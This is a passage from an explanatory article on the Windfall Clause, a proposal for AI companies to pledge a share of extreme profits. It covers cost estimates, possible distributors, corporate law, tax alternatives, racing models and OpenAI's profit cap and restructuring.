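Bostrom's version would have required far larger donations. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the second company would give $1.4 trillion and the third $11 trillion. But a company that loses every dollar above a ceiling has no reason to earn more and a strong reason to hide profits or spend them wastefully. Under the windfall function, a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, before tax. Its total donation also rises smoothly, so one more dollar of profit never triggers a huge bill.

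No company has come close to the 1% threshold. The oil producer Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company in 2018, made a profit of about $111 billion that year, or 0.129% of the gross world product of $85.8 trillion. In 2022 it made even more, about $161 billion, which was around 0.16% of world output. In 2026, the threshold is about $1.2 trillion, more than seven times Aramco's 2022 profit.

Under the clause, Aramco would have owed about $250 million for 2018. Apple, which had the second-highest profit that year, would have owed nothing. These comparisons use profit after tax. The clause applies to profit before tax, but using that figure would not change either company's bracket.

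The 1% rate in the second bracket is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to let the company get used to paying and let the people who distribute the money test their methods while the sums are small. Early payments would also be evidence in court that the company had meant to bind itself. The 20% rate in the next bracket is slightly below the American corporate tax rate of 21%, so the clause would in effect add a second layer of tax on a windfall.

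The clause measures profits against the size of the world economy so that it applies only when a firm's profits are an unusually large share of it. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the threshold would rise from $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion.

The drawback is that the clause would raise relatively little if several companies shared the gains, even if their shareholders as a group became extraordinarily rich. Suppose 20 companies each earn 0.9% of gross world product. Together they earn 18%, but each is just below the threshold, so their donations add up to only 0.16% of gross world product. A single company with the same total profit would donate 5.8%, about 36 times as much.

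*The Windfall Clause* presents the function as an illustration that will probably be replaced by a better one. One alternative would base donations on the total market value of a company's shares, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly favoured this approach. But a company with a high share price and no profits might have to find money it had not yet earned. Alternatively, a company could give shares to a charity when its profits or share price passed a set level, so that the charity would receive part of all later dividends.

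### What the promise costs on the day of signing

Directors considering the clause need to estimate its cost before anyone knows whether the company will succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues do this for an imaginary company in 2019, which they assume has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from AI, starting in 2060, and a 99% chance of never owing anything. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

The OECD forecast a gross world product of $268 trillion for 2060, so the company's profit would be just under 2% of the total and it would owe $488 billion a year. That is more than all Americans gave to charity in 2018. The authors assume that the company would pay the same amount every year for ever. They then reduce the value of each payment by 10% for every year the company has to wait before making it, because 10% is roughly what internet software companies pay for capital. With the first payment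 41 years away, the value of all the payments in 2019 is

$488 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) ≈ $64.9 billion.

Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash in 2015, gave about $414 million that year, in 2010 dollars. *The Windfall Clause* concludes that the clause would cost only about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. This comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it sets the cost of all future payments against a single year of Gilead's giving. At the same discount rate, a promise to match Gilead's donation every year would cost about $4 billion.

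Other choices make the estimate too low. The standard way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year of waiting, which gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. The starting date matters far more. If the same payments began only ten years after signing, the paper's own method would give an expected cost of $17 billion, or $170 billion for a company with a 10% chance of success. The $649 million figure therefore applies to a company for which a windfall is both improbable and two generations away, and a leading developer that expects transformative AI within a few years could not rely on it.

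The cost might also barely show in a company's accounts. A commenter called Ramiro on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, suggested that international accounting rules would not even require a company to disclose such a remote obligation. O'Keefe welcomed the point but wanted an accountant to examine it. If Ramiro is right, investors would hardly notice the clause at first, but they might react sharply once a windfall became likely enough to appear in the accounts.

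### Who would receive the money

"The Windfall Clause" argues that the money should do as much good as possible, with safeguards against corruption and favouritism. It also argues that people around the world should have some say in how the money is spent, and that the terms should be attractive enough for companies to sign. These aims can conflict. For example, a dollar usually achieves most in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere might object if they received nothing. The paper suggests guaranteeing every country a set amount, which would make the scheme more acceptable but somewhat less effective.

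They sketch three possible distributors. The first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would be run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would pay for projects with good evidence behind them. Here is how the money would move if a company earned 2% of gross world product in 2026:

1. The company adds up its worldwide profits, including those of its subsidiaries, and compares the total with an official estimate of gross world product, perhaps from the World Bank.
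2. It applies the windfall function and pays $251 billion to the Fund.
3. The Fund's managers, who come from and live in different countries, choose projects. Several managers must approve each grant, and none may approve a grant that mainly benefits their own country.
4. The Fund pays the projects, within a limit on how much any one country can receive.
5. An outside watchdog checks the spending and can sue the managers if they stray from the Fund's purpose.

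The last step addresses a weakness in American charity law. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that charities contractually give a third party the right to sue.

The Windfall Trust would instead hold the money in equal shares for everyone alive, or perhaps every adult. It could pay people directly or invest on their behalf, and they could sue its trustees. O’Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that one trust for eight billion people looked hard to manage and that there might be one for every 100,000 people, which would mean more than 80,000 trusts.

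Equal shares would be small in today's economy. Divided among about 8.3 billion people, $251 billion is about $30 each per year. Even a company that earned a tenth of gross world product would provide only about $260 each. That would matter to someone in extreme poverty, but it could not replace most people's wages. If the economy were fifty times larger and the population stayed the same, the two payments would be about $1,500 and $13,000. The clause can support people who have lost their jobs only if AI brings enormous growth as well as enormous profits, or if the distributor concentrates on those who need help most.

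The third sketch, the AI for Good Fund, would use AI to pursue widely accepted aims such as the United Nations' goals for reducing poverty and disease. An oversight body would divide the money among specialised teams, or "pods", working on subjects such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Its members might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. Companies could provide AI systems instead of cash, but only when a pod asked for them, to prevent companies from meeting their obligations with products nobody needed.

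The main choice is whether experts decide how to spend the money or everyone is entitled to an equal share. The charity evaluator GiveWell found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. This favours the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, though such programmes could absorb only a fraction of $251 billion a year. The Fund would then have to choose among much larger and more disputed projects, where expertise is less able to resolve disagreements. O'Keefe said that a distributor on this scale would begin to look less like a traditional charity and more like a government. The Windfall Trust avoids many of these decisions by giving people cash to spend as they choose, but individual payments are a poor way to fund shared needs such as vaccine research.

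Each design also offers the company a benefit. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund could require projects to publicise their donor, and companies could take part in the AI for Good Fund's work. The Windfall Trust might buy the company or its assets, which would return some of the money to shareholders. Such a purchase would make signing more attractive but would need close scrutiny, because if the trust overpaid, shareholders would receive money meant for humanity.

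### Can directors promise away shareholders' money?

A company's directors must act in the interests of its owners. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a gift of hundreds of billions of dollars would not breach that duty, at least under the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated.

The argument begins with the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts do not usually second-guess directors who have no personal stake in a decision, inform themselves properly and reasonably believe that it will benefit the company. Charitable gifts can meet this test because they may bring goodwill, even if nobody can measure it. *The Windfall Clause* found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift. In 1990, a Delaware court approved a settlement that allowed a company to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's own art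 collection.

Delaware courts also require gifts to be "reasonable", and they look to the tax code for guidance. At the time, the code let companies deduct donations of up to 10% of their taxable income. A company that earned 10% of gross world product would give away 18% of its profit, well above this guideline. *The Windfall Clause* replies that a court should judge the decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They would have agreed to an expected cost of perhaps $649 million in return for immediate benefits.

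Stock options work in a similar way. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy its shares at a fixed low price. Investors had valued the company at about $100 million earlier that year. Zuckerberg made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used the options in 2012 and 2013. That would have been an absurd salary for a small company in 2005, but granting the options was acceptable because nobody knew what the shares would be worth.

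The analogy supports the principle better than it supports signing in every case, because an expected cost of $170 billion would be much harder to justify by goodwill than one of $649 million. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a firm very close to artificial general intelligence probably could not defend signing at all. Signing may therefore be hardest to defend legally for the companies whose promises would be worth most.

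A court would probably treat the company's promise as binding. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. Some states, including California and New York, also require that someone acted because of the promise, but setting up a fund to receive the money should satisfy this. Shareholders would normally have three years after signing to challenge the decision, so a lawsuit brought once the sums had become enormous would probably come too late. *The Windfall Clause* warns that a court might still depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual.

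Chinese law looked at least as favorable. Article 5 of the Company Law then in force required companies to observe "social morality and business ethics" and to "bear social responsibilities". Nobody could enforce the article, but it made it harder to argue that generosity was improper. Companies could also deduct donations of up to 12% of their profits from taxable income, slightly more than in the United States. Several of China's largest technology companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where directors have much the same freedom as in Delaware.

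None of the authors was an expert in Chinese law, and they call their analysis preliminary. O'Keefe added that political reality might matter more than the wording of the law. A Chinese company that promised a share of its profits to the world would need its government to tolerate the promise for decades.

### Earlier promises of this kind

*The Windfall Clause* cites precedents to show that the clause is less strange than it sounds, and several resemble one part of it. Before Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it announced that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and it followed through the next year. Like the clause, this promise cost little while the company was small and more as it grew. In 2019, OpenAI adopted a "capped-profit" structure that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Anything beyond the caps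 would go to its non-profit parent. American cities that help pay for sports stadiums sometimes have a windfall clause too, which gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a very high price.

The stadium contracts are perhaps the closest match to the Windfall Clause, because they are binding, signed in advance and dependent on an unlikely gain. But the team's owner gets a subsidy in return, which gives the city something to bargain with. AI companies that signed the clause could only hope for goodwill.

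A case from the Belgian Congo shows what can happen when a company waits until it has made its profits before offering to share them. Union Minière mined uranium there and made huge profits from the development of the atomic bomb, then began to fear criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused the cheque because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. The people of the Congo had no contract or other claim to the money, so the decision rested with the company and a colonial official.

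Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income for present and future citizens, held over $1 trillion when the proposal appeared. The fund is good evidence that an institution can manage a windfall on this scale, but weaker evidence that a private company would give one up, because the Norwegian state controls the oil and the beneficiaries can vote.

### Why not simply tax the profits?

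Taxes have advantages over a voluntary promise because every company has to pay them, governments can enforce payment, and elected representatives decide how to spend the money. *The Windfall Clause* accepts this and does not offer the clause as a substitute for taxation. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise discusses the clause alongside taxation, as a "middle-ground approach" in case taxes cannot deal with the profits of a few dominant AI companies.

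The strongest reason to want the clause as well as a tax is that a national tax mostly helps the country that collects it, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall are in the United States or China. If an American company with profits of $2.4 trillion paid the full 21% federal tax, the government would collect $504 billion. If the government then spent 1.2% of that on foreign aid, the share of the American budget that went to aid in 2016, the rest of the world would receive about $6 billion. Under the clause, the same company would give $251 billion to a distributor that could spend it anywhere.

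Spending the money abroad can also achieve more. American health officials consider a programme good value if it provides an extra year of healthy life for less than $50,000, while in poor countries the same benefit can cost as little as $100.

Recent experience with oil and mining shows two more problems with taxes. Politicians often demand a windfall tax when oil prices are high, but Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026) reports that prices have often peaked by the time a law passes. A promise made in advance would already be in force. This advantage may matter less for AI, because a company with a lasting monopoly would still be earning its windfall when legislators acted. But by then it would also have far more money to lobby them.

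Companies can also move profits to countries with low taxes. According to the Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026), multinational oil and mining companies record about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in low-tax jurisdictions. During commodity booms, about 20 cents of each additional dollar of profit ends up in tax havens. The clause would count a company's worldwide profits, so moving them between subsidiaries would not change what the company owed. Governments could also tax worldwide profits, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the revenue.

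A company that paid both a new windfall tax and its full donation might have too little left to invest. *The Windfall Clause* tentatively suggests that a fair, well-designed global tax should replace the clause, but a badly designed national one should not. Since the difference probably can't be defined decades in advance, the paper proposes that an independent international body decide whether to release a company that asks.

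## Would developers sign and keep a windfall commitment?

A company has to sign a windfall clause while a windfall still looks unlikely, and then keep paying after becoming one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues were not sure companies would do either. In *The Windfall Clause* they answered more than a dozen objections and rival proposals, and wrote that they were "not very confident" companies ought to adopt the clause.

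### Why a likely winner might refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a developer that expects to earn trillions of dollars may have reason to sign, because it probably could not keep all the money anyway. Governments might tax or seize it. A company that had signed would give up some of the same money, but it would get credit for doing so voluntarily, starting years before it paid much.

The reply assumes that signing makes a heavy tax less likely. A former equity analyst who writes as Larks questioned this in a long exchange with O'Keefe on *FHI Report*. O'Keefe expected the clause to reduce the chance of new taxes but agreed that it could not prevent them, so a company might have to pay twice. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks adds that the two payments could exceed the profit, because the clause applies to profit before tax and American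 law limits the deduction for gifts. With the clause's top rate of 50% and a corporate tax of 60%, the company would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar of profit. Applying the clause to profit after tax would avoid this.

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that a promise could cost companies little and still do the public much good. They reason that shareholders care very little about money they might lose in 40 years, while a lasting concentration of wealth would be about as harmful whenever it began. The promise might also reassure people long before any payment was due.

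Signing could look like a boast that the company expects to dominate the world economy, which might provoke hostility from politicians. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should suggest that the company doesn't expect this, since directors have a duty to shareholders and will sign more readily if they think a windfall is unlikely. If so, the companies that sign will tend to be the ones least likely to have to pay.

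### A race in which the winner has promised to share

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, gives a different reason to sign. It adds a windfall clause to the 2013 racing model, in which the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. If the winner has promised to share the prize, losing is less bad, so a close rival has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader, and the leader can take more precautions.

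The clause adds two quantities, the share of the prize that the winner must give away (t) and how much the firms dislike seeing the money go to the clause's causes (d). At d = 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

If the AI is safe, the winner's payoff is 1 − td, and the loser's is (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d). The difference between them is (1 − t)e, whereas without a clause it is e. Dividing this difference by the winner's payoff gives the enmity that now drives the race:

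e′ = e(1 − t) ÷ (1 − td).

The leader's safety becomes Δ/e′, again up to a maximum of 1. For a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and mild dislike of the donations (d = 0.2), the formulas give:

| Share pledged | Enmity with the clause | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
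| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by giving away 65% of the prize, because without the clause it has a 60% chance of getting nothing. A larger pledge would cost it money without making the AI any safer.

Firms may also sign before they know who is ahead. If they all pledge everything, the race is completely safe and each can expect 1 − d, so they sign if they would expect less from the race without the pledge. With two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2 (the spread of capabilities in the 2013 model), the race is worth 0.58 to each, and they sign if d is no more than 0.42. With five firms it is worth 0.33, and they sign if d is no more than 0.67. The five firms would therefore accept a clause even if they disliked its causes somewhat more than a rival's victory. Bova and his co-authors conclude that firms have most reason to sign when the race is most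 dangerous.

No firm would want to sign alone, so the clause in the model takes effect only once every competitor has joined. Such an arrangement could be illegal. When a commenter on *FHI Report* suggested a similar one, in which AI companies would insure one another's shareholders, O'Keefe expected antitrust problems.

Bova and his co-authors also argue that firms would rarely want to leave once they learned their positions. The leader in the table would like to renegotiate a 100% pledge down to 65%, but it would still rather keep the original promise than have none. The argument fails for a leader that is further ahead. If its lead is at least as large as e, it would choose full safety without a clause, so it gains nothing from the clause and would rather keep its money. In the two-firm example this happens in

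(1 − 0.5/2)² ≈ 56%

of races. The AI would be just as safe if such a leader left, but the rest of the world would lose its share, and a company that far ahead is the likeliest to earn a windfall. The model therefore supports the clause better as a safety measure than as a way to share wealth.

The safety effect also depends on very large pledges. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative function, a company that earned a tenth of gross world product would give away about 18% of its profit. A pledge of that size raises the leader's safety in the example only from 40% to 47%.

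The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and that the winner pays. Bova and his co-authors recognise that a company with transformative AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They suggest extending the model to include several winners, repeated negotiation and competitors other than firms.

### Who chooses the causes?

Bova and his co-authors assume that every firm values the donations equally, whoever wins. Larks expects the winner's managers to choose where the money goes. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that must donate half its profits. The executive's share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but they direct another 50% to causes they favour. They can't spend that money on themselves, but a very rich person with strong political views may prefer controlling it to having more personal wealth. Their rivals, who may have opposite views, then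 have even more to fear from losing.

The formulas support part of this objection. If the winner values its donations as much as its profits, and the loser dislikes both equally, the clause doesn't change the payoffs, so the leader's safety stays at 40% however much it pledges. If directing the donations is worth more to the executive than the profits, the clause makes the race more dangerous.

A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed distributors outside the company's control. Larks answered that the criticism concerned how companies would probably apply the idea, since managers would have great influence over the design of any trust. Larks also expected little help from boards, which are often weak at technology start-ups.

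As a remedy, Larks suggests that every company name the same beneficiaries in advance. Equal cash payments to everyone would leave managers the least discretion. This is a reason to prefer the Windfall Trust design to a fund run by experts, even if the experts could do more good with each dollar.

### Ways out of the contract

A company could try to escape the commitment by moving the windfall out of the clause's reach. Moving it to subsidiaries would not work, because the clause counts their profits too. Paying it out early as dividends would not work either, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and the donation would be a debt.

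A subtler way to escape the clause is to sell the technology to a company that never signed. Suppose a company's AI is worth $3 trillion, of which the company would owe $2 trillion under the clause and shareholders would keep $1 trillion. A buyer not bound by the clause might pay the full $3 trillion. But the price would count as the seller's profit, so the seller would still owe $2 trillion, and shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. This safeguard works only if the price reflects the windfall. A company that sold promising research early, when a windfall was still a remote possibility, would receive far less and might owe nothing. Its researchers could also leave and found a company that hadn't signed.

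In *Jan Leike* (2022), Cullen O'Keefe published a critique written two years earlier by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Leike imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million on the clause, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike compared this with a libel case that McDonald's brought in 1990 against two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 in ten years against the company's several million dollars, and lost. Even that imbalance was below a thousand to one, so nobody knows how courts would cope with a much larger one.

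Leike's figures fit the version in Bostrom's book, in which a company gives up everything above a trillion dollars. If gross world product were $120 trillion, the same company would owe about $2 trillion under the milder windfall function. It would have less to gain from escaping the commitment, but could still outspend a $10 million defence by about 200,000 to one.

O'Keefe was not very persuaded. One commenter argued that extra lawyers add less and less once a company has hired the best. Richard Ngo pointed out that the intended recipients would also have trillions of dollars at stake and could fight the company if they could raise the funds. Billions of recipients would find it hard to organise, so O'Keefe wanted one recipient or a small number, and a term requiring the company to pay their legal costs.

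These replies assume that the courts still work. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses or lawmakers. They suggested choosing a country with reliable courts and giving the distributor shares in the company. They also suggested giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but this depends on the company handing its best system to the people suing it.

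### What investors would accept

Signing could also make it harder to raise money, because competitors that had not signed could offer investors higher returns. Larks gives the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. If corporate tax takes about a quarter of the profit and the clause takes half, investors are left with 5%, too little for a risky project. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this. The 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world product, so most projects would never face it. But people may invest in a leading AI developer largely for the small chance of profits that large, so the clause could still deter them.

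O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer in 2020 was to pay the donations in shares, which Larks thought would change little, since a company can always sell new shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Another possibility was to exempt investors who arrived after the company had signed. If a company had 80 shares when it signed and then issued 10 more, the most it could owe would fall from 50% of its profits to

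50% × 80/90 ≈ 44%.

A start-up could exploit this by paying its staff and funding its growth with exempt shares, until the clause applied to only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe said that later advice favoured issuing a special class of shares at the time of signing, when they were worth almost nothing, and holding them in trust.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI is an example of what can happen to a promise to share when a developer needs a lot of capital. Its filings for 2016 and 2017, quoted by Fortune (2026), described an organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that wanted AI's benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not specify an amount of money or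 give anyone a right to receive it.

The cap that followed in March 2019 was more concrete. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI introduced it to help raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). In an example from TechCrunch, an investment of $10 million reaches its cap at $1 billion. If it would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion goes to OpenAI's non-profit parent.

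OpenAI negotiated the caps for later investors separately and expected them to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty, so it would matter only if the company grew extraordinarily fast for decades.

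The cap resembled a windfall clause but worked differently:

| | OpenAI's cap on returns | A windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An investor's total return reaches a multiple of the investment | The company's yearly profit reaches a share of gross world product |
| What happens above the limit | All further returns go to the non-profit | The company gives away part of each further dollar |
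| Who receives the money | The non-profit that controls the company | A distributor outside the company |
| Who can defend it | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | The distributor, which has a contract |

The cap would have shared far more of an extreme windfall than a windfall clause would, because investors would have received nothing more after reaching it. It could also take effect much sooner, since an investor with a single-digit cap might reach it through ordinary commercial success. A windfall clause would cost that investor almost nothing unless the company became one of the largest earners in history.

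### What replaced the cap

OpenAI's need for money explains its move to drop the profit cap more convincingly than the reason Altman gave. In May 2025 he told staff that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). A windfall for any one company would be less likely if several shared the market, but a cap meant only for a windfall would then have cost investors little, and they would have had less reason to want it removed. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw ordinary shares, and perhaps a stronger voice for shareholders, as critical to raising the billions that OpenAI still needed.

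OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received 26% of its shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this extra holding only as "significant".

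Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that all the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that the Foundation keeps exactly 26%:

| Total paid out to owners | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

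The new structure gives the Foundation more money if OpenAI does moderately well and much less if it earns a windfall. The extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row, but any new shares the company sells to others would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with over half of OpenAI, because it was giving up a claim to trillions of dollars if AGI went well (reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it counts the non-profit's large shareholding as a benefit.

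The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. It had owned the shares for only two months, so that ratio is weak evidence of how much it will give in future. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI therefore began to share its gains long before any windfall, but the Foundation's board decides who benefits, and nobody outside has a claim to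 a share.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring proceed. Under these, directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and the company had to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. But the attorneys general did not preserve the cap. A windfall clause would give its distributor a contract to defend, but a distributor short of money might trade an uncertain claim on trillions for a large sum now.

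OpenAI never signed a windfall clause, so its case is limited evidence about them, but it suggests how hard it is to make a promise last. The cap was in place for six years, while the hypothetical company in O'Keefe and colleagues' cost estimate would not make its first payment for 41 years.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its promises. On 26 April 2026 it published five new principles, which BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes as a replacement for the Charter. The news site Index.vn found that they contain fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for others, including a recommendation that governments consider new economic structures. Not For Private Gain maintains that the agreements with the attorneys general still require the company to follow the Charter. It has asked OpenAI to confirm the Charter's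 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and help it instead.

### Other companies' promises

In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had signed a windfall clause, or anything similar, and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. Since then OpenAI, which had helped fund the proposal, has moved to a more conventional structure.

Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI also chose to become public benefit corporations. This status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not commit the companies to give away any particular amount. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook had earlier endorsed an even vaguer principle, that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly".

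Some pledges come from individuals instead of companies. The Founders Pledge binds technology entrepreneurs to give part of the proceeds to charity when they sell their shares. The better-known Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half their wealth, is not binding. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred to focus on companies because there are far fewer of them to persuade. A founder's pledge also doesn't cover other shareholders' profits, and the founder usually chooses the causes.

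### Public shareholdings and taxes

When OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). The next month, the company was reportedly exploring whether to give the US government 5% of its shares so that more of the public would benefit from AI's growth (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO*, 2026).

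A 5% government stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $25 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation. Unlike a windfall clause, the stake would have value from the first day, with no threshold to reach. But it would share less of an extreme windfall, and with fewer people. If OpenAI earned $2.4 trillion in a year and paid it all to shareholders, the government would receive $120 billion before any tax, while the windfall function would provide $251 billion. A government that owns part of a company also profits when the company grows, which could make it less willing to slow the company down for safety.

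O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a broader version, a "Sovereign Automation Fund". A government or non-profit would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to the fund's members, who might include everyone in the world. Members would also get votes that they could not sell. Companies would get used to the arrangement while the sums were small, whereas a windfall clause requires little of a company until it has a great deal to lose.

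The main obstacles to buying large stakes in several leading companies are the extreme cost and the companies' resistance. Owning parts of competing firms could also break antitrust law. Directors often use a "poison pill", which makes a takeover ruinously expensive, to stop a buyer from acquiring even 10–15% of a company. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent, would make it impossible to buy meaningful control. A government could take shares by force, but American courts might require it to pay for them. A company that offers its shares, as OpenAI considered doing, removes most of these obstacles, but it decides how much to offer and to whom.

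Breaking up a dominant AI company would be another way to spread the gains, but American antitrust law allows a monopoly unless the company used forbidden methods to get or keep it. If AI naturally favours one or two large suppliers, a company could earn a windfall without breaking the law.

A tax would not depend on any company's goodwill, but Larks objected that heavy taxes on profits discourage investment and could leave everyone poorer in the long run. Larks cited the Chamley–Judd result, an economic argument for taxing people's income or spending rather than their investments. O'Keefe pointed to newer research that supports some taxes on capital, but admitted it was unclear how far that research supported a windfall clause. He still preferred company promises to legislation, partly because he would have fewer people to persuade and partly because he thought promises were easier to make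 permanent. OpenAI's cap is a reason to doubt the second point, and the public had no vote on it, whereas voters can remove a government that repeals a tax.

A public shareholding could give people such a vote. Members of the Sovereign Automation Fund would vote on how AI companies are run. O'Keefe and colleagues, however, wanted any shares donated under a windfall clause to carry no votes, partly to avoid legal problems. Under their clause, a company's owners would share the money but stay in charge of the AI.

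## Sharing the income and sharing control

Someone who owns an AI company and gives away half its profits still decides what the AI does, whom it obeys and how long the payments continue. The people who receive the money share the income, but they share control only if they have some power over those decisions, for example through a vote, a veto, a court that can stop the owner, or a capable AI of their own.

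Income can bring some control, because money pays for lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a windfall clause to limit the political influence of a few very rich shareholders. But an owner who gives away half of an enormous fortune is still far more powerful than anyone who receives a small part of it.

### One generous ruler or many people with some power

In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to secure epsilon-magnanimity, meaning small but guaranteed generosity in a very rich world. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be generous. They don't compare the two. Someone who receives the same payment either way might not notice a difference at first.

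The difference in security appears over time. Suppose each powerful actor has a 1% chance per year of permanently giving up generosity. A single ruler then has a 37% chance of still being generous after a century. With ten such actors, the chance that at least one is still generous is about 99%, and in a rich enough world one may be sufficient. The 99% figure assumes the ten change their minds independently. Fierce competition could pressure all of them to stop giving at once.

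People under a generous ruler have also not consented to the arrangement and cannot bargain over it or leave. Bostrom and colleagues did value control as well as income, and cited United Nations human rights treaties as evidence of wide agreement that individuals should have substantial rights and power. They noted that the two leading AI powers had not fully joined this agreement. China had not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which concerns control, and the United States had not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights, which concerns income.

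Mistakes are the hardest problem for a single ruler, even a kind one. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, including everyone the AI affects. A social network whose algorithm keeps users engaged by polarising them may be directly aligned but socially misaligned. In theory, the two kinds of alignment would coincide if the operator were perfectly altruistic, but an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or whose society changes its mind, becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the operator.

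A ruler who sincerely wants to follow public opinion may also find that it gives no clear instruction. Imagine three equally large groups that rank three uses for a windfall:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Health care | Cash | Research |
| B | Cash | Research | Health care |
| C | Research | Health care | Cash |

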